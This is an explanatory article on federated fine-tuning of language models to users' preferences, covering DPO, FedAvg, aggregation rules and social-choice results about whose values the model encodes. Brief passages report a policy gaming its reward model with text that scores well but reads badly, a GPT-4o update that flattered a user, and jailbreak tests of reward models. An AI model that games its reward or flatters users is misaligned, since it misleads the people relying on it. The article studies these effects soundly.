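# Federated fine-tuning of foundation models to users' preferences, and whose values the model ends up encoding

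## How a shared model learns from preferences that stay with the users

Federated fine-tuning to users' preferences adjusts one large AI model to what many people want from it without gathering their data in one place. It combines preference tuning with federated learning. Preference tuning takes a pre-trained language model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, and trains it further on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Federated learning trains a shared model while each participant, or client, keeps its own data. Each client computes a result from its data and sends it to a central server, which combines the results. A client may be one person's phone or, in some studies, a whole group, such as the people who answered a survey in one country.

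Federated learning and preference tuning existed separately before researchers combined them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. The preference tuning of chatbots goes back to a method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write and compare answers, and they stated that the resulting model followed the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

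Federated training could in principle replace the contractors with a great many users. Those users will disagree, so the server needs a formula to combine their conflicting preferences into one model. Measurements of the training can show how the formula handles the disagreement, but they cannot settle the normative question of whose preferences ought to count.

### From comparisons to a trained model

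The model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the user prefers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warm reply acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests one quick run-through before resting. Some people would prefer the warm reply and others the blunt one.

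The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It gives each response a score r and assumes that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

P(1 over 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the warm reply scores 2 and the blunt one 1, the probability that the user prefers the warm one is σ(1), or 73 per cent. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single score for a prompt and response. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected pairs, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

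The model can fit contradictory labels, but only by treating them as noise around one underlying score for each reply. If 60 of 100 labels favour the warm reply, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The difference is the same whether a hundred people each lean slightly towards warmth or sixty always want it and forty never do.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then serves as the target for a second model, the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process goes wrong, since the reward model is only an approximation of what people want and the policy can find text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert lists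 repeated text, sudden switches of language and confident but false mathematics among the results. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref a fixed copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

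The size of β strongly affects how much disagreement the trained policy preserves. The optimal policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model is equally likely to give the warm and the blunt reply, and the reward model scores the warm one higher by 1, then with β = 1 the trained policy gives the warm reply 73 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the warm reply rise to e¹⁰ to one, or about 22,000 to one.

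Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They solved the formula for the best policy backwards, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from a preference pair and two copies of the language model:

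L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other. Each step of direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, and the step is larger where the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. The policy need not generate anything during training. For a client with little computing power that is a real saving.

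Size is the remaining obstacle, because a client cannot easily train or transmit billions of parameters. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping the large model fixed and training a small correction to it. For a weight matrix W₀, they train two thin matrices, B and A, and use W₀ + BA in place of W₀. In GPT-3, such a matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4 (the narrow dimension of B and A), the correction needs about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices this way reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

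This small set of added weights is called an adapter. In a federated system, the clients and the server usually exchange only the adapter, though each client still needs a copy of the large model to train it. A client can also keep an adapter to itself, and many personal versions of a shared model work this way.

### One round of federated averaging

Suppose there are M clients, and let F_m(φ) be the average loss of a model with parameters φ on the data of client m. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the method of McMahan and colleagues, looks for the single set of parameters that minimises

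F(φ) = Σ p_m F_m(φ),

where the weights p_m add up to 1. In the original method p_m is the client's share of all the training examples. Training runs in rounds, and each round has three steps.

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy for some steps on its own data, looking only at its own loss F_m.
3. The clients return their altered parameters, and the server takes the weighted average as the new global model.

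A toy reward model with one parameter, w, illustrates the arithmetic. A warm reply scores w and a blunt reply scores 0, so the model predicts a preference for warmth with probability σ(w). The server sends out w = 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. Three clients hold such pairs, and all take part. Client A has 60 pairs and always chose the warm reply, while clients B and C have 30 and 10 and always chose the blunt one. Each client takes two gradient steps with a learning rate of 1. Client A's first step moves w to 0.5. Its second step is smaller, because the prediction has improved, and moves w to 0.88. Clients B and C each end at −0.88.

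| Client | Pairs | Weight p_m | Prefers | w after local training | Weight × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.6 | warm | +0.88 | +0.53 |
| B | 30 | 0.3 | blunt | −0.88 | −0.26 |
| C | 10 | 0.1 | blunt | −0.88 | −0.09 |

The new global model has w = 0.18 and gives a 54 per cent probability that the warm reply is preferred, although two out of three clients want the blunt one. If the server had weighted the clients equally, w would have been −0.29 and the probability 43 per cent, so the model would have favoured the blunt reply.

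Averaging the parameters of large neural networks does not necessarily produce a usable model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did better on the full training set than either original network. Every round of federated averaging starts from a common model, and preference tuning also starts from a common pre-trained one, so the favourable case applies at least at the start. The longer the clients train between rounds, the further each one moves towards its own optimum and away from the shared one, a problem known as client drift.

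### Policy, reward model or scores

A designer who wants to federate preference tuning has to choose what the clients contribute, and published systems have made three different choices.

The most direct method is to federate the policy itself. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, analyses a version in which each selected client runs several steps of DPO on its own preference pairs and sends its parameters to the server, which averages them, typically weighting each client by its number of pairs. In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each client instead runs reinforcement learning on a reward that adds the user's feedback to the task's own reward. The server takes an unweighted average, so a client with ten judgements counts as much as one with a thousand. In both systems, clients have to train the shared language model itself, or at least an adapter for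 it.

Federating the reward model is less demanding for the device. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, trained a simplified reward model this way, a "binary selector" that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs which is better. An ordinary reward model has to process the two responses separately and keep both computations in memory at once, which the selector does not need to do. Every pair goes into the training data twice, once in each order, so that the selector cannot learn to favour a response because of its position.

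The clients' work ends once federated averaging has produced a global selector. The server then generates pairs of responses to its own prompts, labels them with the selector, and trains the policy on those labels with DPO. The selector can be much smaller than the policy. In one set-up, a selector with half a billion parameters labelled data for a policy with seven billion.

On this route, the users' preferences reach the policy only through the selector's predictions about prompts that the users may never have seen. The labels also lose the strength of each predicted preference, because the server records only which response the selector rates as more probable. A selector that gives the warm reply a 55% probability produces the same label as one that gives it 95%.

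In the lightest design, clients return only scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) and *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) both keep the policy on the server throughout. The server generates responses and sends them to every client. Each client scores them with its own local reward model and returns the scores. An aggregation rule then combines the scores for each response into a single number. This number replaces r in the RLHF objective, which keeps its drift penalty.

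The clients in the 2025 experiments are countries, and the data comes from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. One question is whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, too little, or about the right amount. The policy outputs one number for each option, summing to 1, and a country's score reflects how close those numbers are to the predicted split of opinion among its people.

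The predictions come from PluralLLM, a small model that the groups had trained together earlier by federated learning. So the groups did exchange parameters in this system, but before the stage that trains the policy. The scores measure how well the policy forecasts survey answers. They don't test whether it would behave in conversation as those respondents would wish.

The choice of design affects how easily anyone can see a conflict and decide what to do about it. With scores, the server can compare how every group rated the same response. It can then take the mean, take the lowest score, or give more weight to a group that has done badly so far. With averaged parameters, the conflict is spread across millions of small sums, and finding out which replies a client disliked takes further tests because the client's adapter doesn't show this directly.

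### Clients who see different things and clients who disagree

Federated learning has always had to handle clients whose data differ. For example, one person types about football and another about tax law, so neither phone holds a representative sample. In this ordinary data heterogeneity, clients see different inputs but would give the same input the same label. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, contrast it with preference heterogeneity, where clients give opposite labels to the same pair of responses.

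The remedies differ because a single model can, in principle, satisfy clients who only see different inputs. If some ask about football and others about tax law, more data and more rounds will help it learn both. But no amount of data yields one ranking that suits both a person who wants the warm reply and a person who wants the blunt one. If equal numbers of equally weighted clients want each, the best a shared Bradley-Terry model can do on that pair is give both replies the same score, which is no better than guessing. DPO has the same problem at the first step, because two clients who start from the same policy and label the same pair oppositely compute exactly opposite gradients, which cancel when weighted equally.

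Published work does not always separate differences in prompts from differences in preferences. Jiang's convergence analysis uses a single constant to bound how far clients' gradients may lie from their average, whether the cause is different prompts or opposed tastes. Wu and colleagues use "preference heterogeneity" to mean variation in prompts as well as in preferences. For their question-answering benchmark, they divided Reddit questions from 18 subject areas among 200 clients, gave each question to only one client, and took the answer with more likes as the preferred one. These clients therefore differ chiefly in topic. Their summarisation benchmark follows 53 individual labellers, but those labellers had held meetings to bring their judgements into line. A good result on either benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that a method works for people who flatly disagree.

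To create disagreement between clients, Kim and colleagues had a language model write response pairs that differed in difficulty (elementary or PhD-level) or in humour, and assigned 40 simulated clients to the four combinations of taste. This gives clean opposite labels and lets the experimenter control how many there are, but such tastes don't involve anyone's convictions.

Some preferences are about style, such as a response's tone, length, layout or level. Others express values, meaning views about what is right or important, or about what a model should be willing to say. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, along with subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. Srewa and colleagues use Pew questions about politics, religion and race, which come closer to values.

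The loss functions treat labels from both kinds of preference identically. An experiment on humour can therefore show whether a method can handle opposite labels, but not how people with opposed moral views would label real responses or whether both sides would accept some third response.

Preferences about style are also hard to separate from preferences about values in practice. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model affirmed a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. Preference data that reward support over accuracy can reinforce this behaviour. A user who picks the kinder of two replies is expressing a preference about tone, but training on many thousands of such choices can make the model less honest.

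### What leaves the device

In all three designs, the prompts, the responses a user compared and the labels stay with the client. When the policy or the reward model is federated, the client sends back either its updated parameters or the difference between them and the parameters it received. In the scores-only design, it sends back only scores. But when the client is a country, the data are local only to that country, and someone has already collected the individual answers.

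The updates that clients send to the server still carry information about their data. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more about a user than the raw data, and will generally contain much less. But they noted that in a simple model with one parameter for each word, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words that person typed. They added that dense neural networks are harder to attack, though attacks remain possible, and that users still have to place some trust in the server. Grouping clients by taste also reveals to the server which of them are similar. In FedBiscuit, a variant by Wu and colleagues, clients report how well each of several selectors fits their data, and the server uses these reports to put similar clients together.

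A group's scores can reveal its predicted preferences to the server. One measure in the 2025 study by Srewa and colleagues is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the policy's answer and the group's predicted distribution. The server knows the answer it sent, so each score gives it one linear equation in the direction of the unknown distribution. For a question with four options, four sufficiently different answers let the server solve for the whole prediction. Random variation in the group's predictor would make the result less exact but would not guarantee privacy.

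Keeping raw data on the device therefore reduces what a server holds and what a thief could steal from it, but does not alone provide a formal privacy guarantee. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own system and suggest additional measures for applications that need such a guarantee, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit how much any one person's data can alter the output. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, instead hides individual clients' updates from the server, which sees only their sum.

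## What theory says about averaging users who disagree

Suppose that 70 of every 100 clients prefer reply A to reply B, the other 30 prefer B, and each client holds one label on this pair. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model then has a reward difference of

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

The reward model represents the split accurately, but the policy may not reproduce it. If the starting model gives both replies the same probability, the optimal policy's odds of giving A rather than B are (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 1, the policy gives A 70 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the clients who prefer B almost never see it.

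### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

A low β amplifies even narrow majorities. The table gives the probability that the optimal policy answers with A, again from equal starting odds.

| Clients who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

DPO, which skips the reward model, produces the same policy, because its loss on the same labels is smallest when β times the change in the policy's log-odds equals 0.85.

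*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude, and traces the effect to the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model and also rewards it for spreading its probability over many replies. A single weight, β, controls both, so lowering it to let the model learn more from users also weakens the incentive for variety.

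The paper's remedy, Soft Preference Learning, uses separate coefficients for variety (a) and closeness to the starting model (b). The best policy is then proportional to π_ref^(b/a) · exp(r/a). When a = 1 and the starting odds are equal, this policy reproduces the 70/30 split for any b.

Raising β causes a different problem when the starting model leans one way. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses the case in which the policy's probability for a reply is proportional to the starting model's probability times the reward model's, which corresponds to β = 1. If 70 per cent of clients prefer A but the starting model gives it only 1 per cent, the trained policy gives it about 2 per cent. With β = 0.1, A would rise to 98 per cent. Any single β is therefore a compromise between amplifying the majority and preserving the starting model's bias. According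 to the paper, replacing the KL divergence with another member of the same family, the f-divergences, does not remove the starting model's bias.

These formulas describe the optimum for a policy that can give any probability to any reply. A real network has limited flexibility, and its training may stop well before the optimum, so the amplification may be weaker in practice.

### Client weights as votes

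The example above weighted every client equally. More generally, if each client always labels a pair the same way, the best-fitting probability that A beats B is the total weight of the clients who prefer A. The weights p_m in federated averaging therefore act as voting weights.

The way a server weights users can reverse which answer the model prefers, even when the users' opinions stay the same. Consider one user with 500 preference pairs who always prefers A, and nine users with 10 pairs each who always prefer B. If the server weights users by their amount of data, the first user has 85 per cent of the weight (500/590), and the fitted difference in reward is ln(500/90) = 1.7 in favour of A. If it weights them equally, B has 90 per cent of the weight, and the difference is 2.2 in favour of B. With β = 0.1, weighting by data gives odds of about 28 million to 1 for A, while equal weighting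 gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 for B.

Weighting clients by how much data they have has a technical justification, since it makes the federated objective identical to the average loss over one pooled dataset. Each label then has equal influence. If clients are weighted equally instead, and each client is a country, a small country has as much influence as a large one.

How the server selects clients can change these votes again. In the federated DPO algorithm that Jiang analyses, the server rescales the data weights in each round so that they add up to 1 among the selected clients. Suppose it selects three of the ten users at random. The heavy user takes part in 30 per cent of rounds and holds 500/520 of the weight in those rounds, which averages 29 per cent over all rounds. With small local updates, training then behaves roughly as if the heavy user had 29 per cent of the votes instead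 of 85, so B wins.

### What several local steps change

If each client takes one gradient step on all its data before the server averages, the averaged step is exactly a gradient step on the weighted objective. Repeated rounds with a suitable step size then converge to the optimum of that objective, at least when it is convex. With more local steps, client drift moves the result away from that optimum.

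The one-parameter reward model used earlier shows the size of the effect, with A now scoring w and B scoring 0. Seventy per cent of the clients always prefer A, the rest always prefer B, and they train with a step size of 0.1. With one local step per round, w settles at 0.85, which gives a predicted probability of 70 per cent that A is preferred, matching the share of clients who prefer it. With 100 local steps, w settles at about 1.13, or 76 per cent, and with 1,000 at about 1.89, or 87 per cent. If β = 0.1, going from 1 to 100 local steps raises the policy's odds for A from about 4,800:1 to about 80,000:1.

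Long local training drives the first group's copies towards some high value c and the second group's towards −c. The server averages them to about 0.7c − 0.3c = 0.4c, and c keeps growing with the number of steps. Drift therefore favours the majority in this case, but not always. If each client has a finite optimum of its own, long local training pulls the result towards the weighted average of those optima, which may lie on either side of the optimum for the combined loss.

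### The error floor in federated DPO

Jiang proves how close federated DPO comes to a point where the gradient of the weighted loss F is zero. When all N clients take part in each of R rounds, and the step size η is at most 1/(8LE), the average squared size of the gradient over the run is at most

2(F(φ₀) − F*)/(ηER) + 2Lηζ²/N + 8L²η²Eκ².

Here φ₀ is the starting model, F* is the lowest possible loss, E is the number of local steps per round, and L bounds how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. The noise from training on small random batches is at most ζ². The gradient diversity, which is the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the gradient for all clients together, is at most κ².

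More rounds shrink the first term and more clients shrink the second. Neither affects the third, so an error floor proportional to κ² remains. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) call this floor irreducible at a fixed step size and try to lower it by giving each client a private adapter.

The floor shrinks as the step size does. When η falls in proportion to 1/√R, the third term falls in proportion to 1/R, though smaller steps also slow early training. The formula is also only an upper bound. It still includes the κ² term when every client takes part and runs a single local step, even though there is no drift in that case.

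Jiang also states a lower bound of order Eκ²/S or ζ/√(SR), where S clients take part per round, and concludes that the dependence on heterogeneity is intrinsic. The first expression contains no step size, so it cannot be a lower bound for training with shrinking steps, where the upper bound goes to zero.

#### Disagreement at the exact optimum

Optimising the model perfectly does not remove the users' disagreement. In the one-parameter example, the combined gradient is zero at w = 0.85, but a client who prefers A still has a gradient of size 0.3 that would raise w, and one who prefers B has a gradient of size 0.7 that would lower it. The gradient diversity is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and in this example it is the same for every w.

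The loss at that optimum is 0.36 for each client who prefers A and 1.20 for each who prefers B. A separate model for each client could bring both losses close to zero. Smaller steps and more communication remove the optimisation error, but these losses remain as long as all clients share one reward model.

#### Assumptions and neural networks

The theorem covers log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. It also requires bounded noise, bounded gradient diversity and gradients that change smoothly. Under these assumptions, L grows in proportion to sequence length, so longer responses require smaller steps. Jiang notes that extending the theorem to transformers, the networks behind current language models, requires further assumptions. A small gradient also does not guarantee a good solution in a neural network.

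Adapters add another complication, which Jiang leaves to future work. If the server averages the two thin matrices B and A separately, the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the clients' corrections BA. For example, suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client has B = 1 and A = 1 while another has B = −1 and A = −1. Both clients have a correction of 1, but the averaged matrices are both 0, so their product is 0 instead of 1.

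Jiang's experiments do not show the κ² floor directly. Five clients, each with 120 preference pairs, trained DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters. Raising the number of local steps from 1 to 3 to 6 lowered the final gradient measure from about 0.87 to 0.10 to 0.04. Jiang attributes this to the tiny step size of 0.0001, which makes the drift term negligible, so extra local steps only speed up training.

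### Averaging as a voting rule

When there are more than two replies, the fitted rewards rank them, and social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, offers ways to judge that ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled Bradley-Terry learning ranks replies by their Borda count, which they define as the average probability that a reply beats another reply.

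At the best fit, the model's predicted wins for each reply match the wins in the data, apart from a small correction for the penalty that keeps scores finite. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. Suppose 60 per cent of clients rank a warm reply first, a blunt one second, and a careless version of the blunt one last. The other 40 per cent rank the blunt reply first, the careless one second and the warm one last. The blunt reply wins the Borda count, although most clients prefer the warm one.

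| Reply | Share against warm | Share against blunt | Share against careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Blunt | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Careless | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

The blunt reply gets the highest reward, although 60 per cent of clients put the warm one first. If the careless reply had not been in the comparison set, the warm one would have scored highest. What the model learns therefore depends partly on which alternatives someone chose to generate. Near-duplicate replies can also change the result, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work in which reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss protects against them.

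The majority could also make the warm reply win by lying. If its members labelled the careless reply as better than the blunt one, the blunt reply's total would fall to 0.8 and the warm reply would win with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who label data for RLHF have the same incentive to lie that has long been known among voters in Borda count elections.

#### Weak preferences and strong ones

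Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content.

Suppose that when an answer mentions a grant, 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit and 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average benefit by 1.2 units, but 80 per cent of users prefer the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also see some value in giving extreme preferences less weight, since catering to the most extreme users could be dangerous.

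Bradley-Terry learning does rank replies by average benefit if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for every reply. The grant violates these conditions because it matters far more to one group than to the other.

#### What carries over from the Borda result

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each reply any score. It also holds for federated averaging that weights clients by how much data they have, as long as training reaches the optimum of the pooled loss. With other client weights, the win probabilities are weighted too. But users' devices will hold replies that some earlier model generated for the users' own prompts, rather than uniformly random pairs. Some comparisons will therefore be much more common than others, and the exact Borda formula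 no longer applies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models, built on language models, on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the labels favour the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. They tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 4 per cent of cases, and the model trained on both sets did so in 25 per cent. The labels conflict because of two labelling instructions rather than two groups of users, but the combined model was still trained on the same kind of contradictory labels.

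Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. From that range they calculate how much of the variation in scores the replies themselves explain. In one version this share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness labels, 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels and 53 per cent for the two together. A designer can therefore treat a low share as a sign of conflict that a single score would not show, even if nobody recorded which labels came from which group.

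### When the model ranks against a unanimous preference

If every user prefers one reply to another, the shared model should too, a requirement called Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard reward learning can violate both this requirement and another called pairwise majority consistency. The second requires the reward model to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of replies, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

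Their theorem concerns linear reward models, which score each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. It covers every loss function that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, as long as its minimum is not at a reward difference of zero. These include the Bradley-Terry loss.

Their proof uses six replies, and a version with two named features makes the mechanism easier to follow. Let each reply have a level of warmth and a level of accuracy:

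- reply a has warmth 2 and accuracy 1;
- reply b has warmth 1 and accuracy 1;
- reply c has warmth 0 and accuracy 0.

Reply a is warmer than b and equally accurate, while b is both warmer and more accurate than c. Seventy per cent of clients like warmth and care four times as much about accuracy, so they rank a over b over c. The other 30 per cent dislike warmth and are indifferent to accuracy, so they rank the replies in the opposite order. The vote is 70/30 both for a over b and for b over c, so the best fit gives the two pairs the same difference in reward. It therefore gives warmth a weight of about 0.58 and accuracy a weight of zero.

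The example then adds a reply c′ that is very slightly less warm than c and half that much more accurate. The first group prefers c′ to c because it is more accurate, and the second because it is less warm. The fitted model gives accuracy no weight and warmth a positive weight, so it ranks c above c′. The unanimous comparison is in the training data, but the two replies differ so little that it hardly affects the loss. The full construction also adds near-copies of a and b, and the linear model could have produced the majority's complete ranking.

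#### Possible repairs

Ge and colleagues first considered a loss that penalises disagreement with the majority on each pair instead of with each voter. This satisfies majority consistency but can violate Pareto optimality. They proved that every linear rule that depends only on which side has the majority can violate it too.

They then designed a rule that meets both requirements. It counts how many other replies each reply beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it chooses the reply with the highest count among those that a linear reward could place there without contradicting any unanimous preference. The calculation is efficient, but it requires the majority preference for each pair of replies and a list of the preferences that are unanimous. A federated server would have to estimate both across clients, which is difficult when each user compares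 replies to different prompts.

#### From linear models to networks

The Pareto failure depends on the limits of the reward model. If the reward function is unrestricted and all pairs of replies are compared equally often, the Borda result applies, so a reply that every user prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. Majority consistency can still fail, as in the example with the careless reply.

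A reward model that trains only the last layer on top of a frozen language model is linear in this sense, so the theorem applies to it. If the whole network is trained, it can learn new features and may fit the unanimous comparison. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) later introduced a practical algorithm that violated both requirements less often than linear Bradley-Terry learning on synthetic and real preference data. Whether the algorithm can be extended to non-linear reward models is still an open question.

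### The cost of pooling for a minority

The axioms only ask whether the ranking is reasonable. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead asked how much a group loses when its labels go into a common pool. They proved that the policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of the group's own best policy by at least

λ ε (1 − η_u) / (64 β² L_π D²).

Here η_u is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how far its preferences differ from those of the other groups. L_π is a smoothness constant, D limits the size of the reply's features, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is zero when some features are redundant. The bound increases as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The paper's proof sketch bounds the loss by the square of the error in the group's reward parameters, which would suggest squaring ε(1 − η_u) as well, but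 the bound would still increase in the same two cases.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It rules out a pooled reward that gives every group its own best policy. The conclusion is less surprising than the name suggests, because no single policy can be best for two groups whose best policies differ. The theorem also assumes a linear reward. In a large network with redundant features, λ can be close to zero, in which case the bound guarantees almost nothing.

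Their experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to simulate two groups of users with conflicting preferences, then trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the groups' preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
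| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

At 10:1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority was below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so it favoured the reply they had rejected more often than not.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead propose fitting a separate reward model for each group and training the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. If the groups are unknown, their algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts the user's labels, refits the models and repeats. Suppose one group gets a reward of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other the reverse. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the MaxMin policy gives A half the time, whether the groups split 50/50 or 99/1. A policy that maximises average reward would always give the larger group's choice.

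In the tests with simulated users, the MaxMin policy beat the starting model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons for one group and 60 per cent for the other. A single reward trained on equal numbers from both groups reached 56 and 52 per cent. These differences are tentative because GPT-4 both played the users and judged the comparisons, and there were only 50 prompts.

### A family of rules from minimum to maximum

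When clients return scores, the server can choose a rule between the average and the minimum. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of such rules with one adjustable number, α. For scores r₁ to r_N,

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) · ln[ (1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ) ],

and α = 0 stands for the ordinary average. As α becomes very negative, the result approaches the lowest score, and as it becomes very large it approaches the highest.

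Suppose three groups score three replies. Reply X gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Reply Y gets 0.5 from all three groups. Reply Z gets 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Reply | Minimum | α = −10 | Average (α = 0) | α = 10 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.21 | **0.60** | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Y | **0.50** | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.47 | **0.89** | **1.00** |

The same scores can make any of the three replies the winner, depending on how the scores are combined. X, which two groups like and the third dislikes, has the highest average. Y, which nobody loves or hates, has the highest minimum, and Z has the highest maximum because one group is delighted with it.

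Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms. One is symmetry, meaning that swapping the groups' names changes nothing. Another is the Pigou-Dalton principle, that moving reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one should not make the result worse. The formula satisfies this principle only when α is zero or negative. With α = 10, for example, replacing Z's scores with their average would lower its result from 0.89 to 0.47.

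#### Comparing scores across groups

The rules other than the average require scores that mean the same thing for every group. Bradley-Terry training does not ensure this, because it determines only the differences between a client's scores. In the example, if 1 were added to all of the third group's scores, the average would still select X, but the minimum would switch from Y to X because the third group would no longer have the lowest score on any reply. The choice also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on the choice as multiplying α by 10.

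Srewa and colleagues avoid part of this problem in *APPA* by keeping all scores between 0 and 1, though a score of 0.5 may still represent different levels of satisfaction in two groups. Their method starts from Park and colleagues' formula and lets the groups' weights change during training.

The result also depends on where the server takes the minimum. With α very negative, the rule of Park and colleagues uses the lowest score for each reply, while MaxMin-RLHF uses the lowest of the groups' average rewards under the whole policy. If the two groups that want opposite replies, A and B, are also offered a third reply that gives each group 0.4, the rule of Park and colleagues selects this compromise, because A and B each score 0 with one of the groups. MaxMin-RLHF instead alternates evenly between A and B, because that gives each group an average of 0.5.

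#### Limits of the theory and strategic labels

Park and colleagues also prove how the resulting policy's quality depends on the amount of data, assuming that all users' reward functions share one set of features and differ only in how they weight them. One part of the error shrinks only as each user supplies more labels, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels per user. More users can help the system learn the shared features, but they cannot make up for having only ten labels from a particular person. They also applied several values of α to language models, but they combined scores for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries, so the test involved no disagreement between people.

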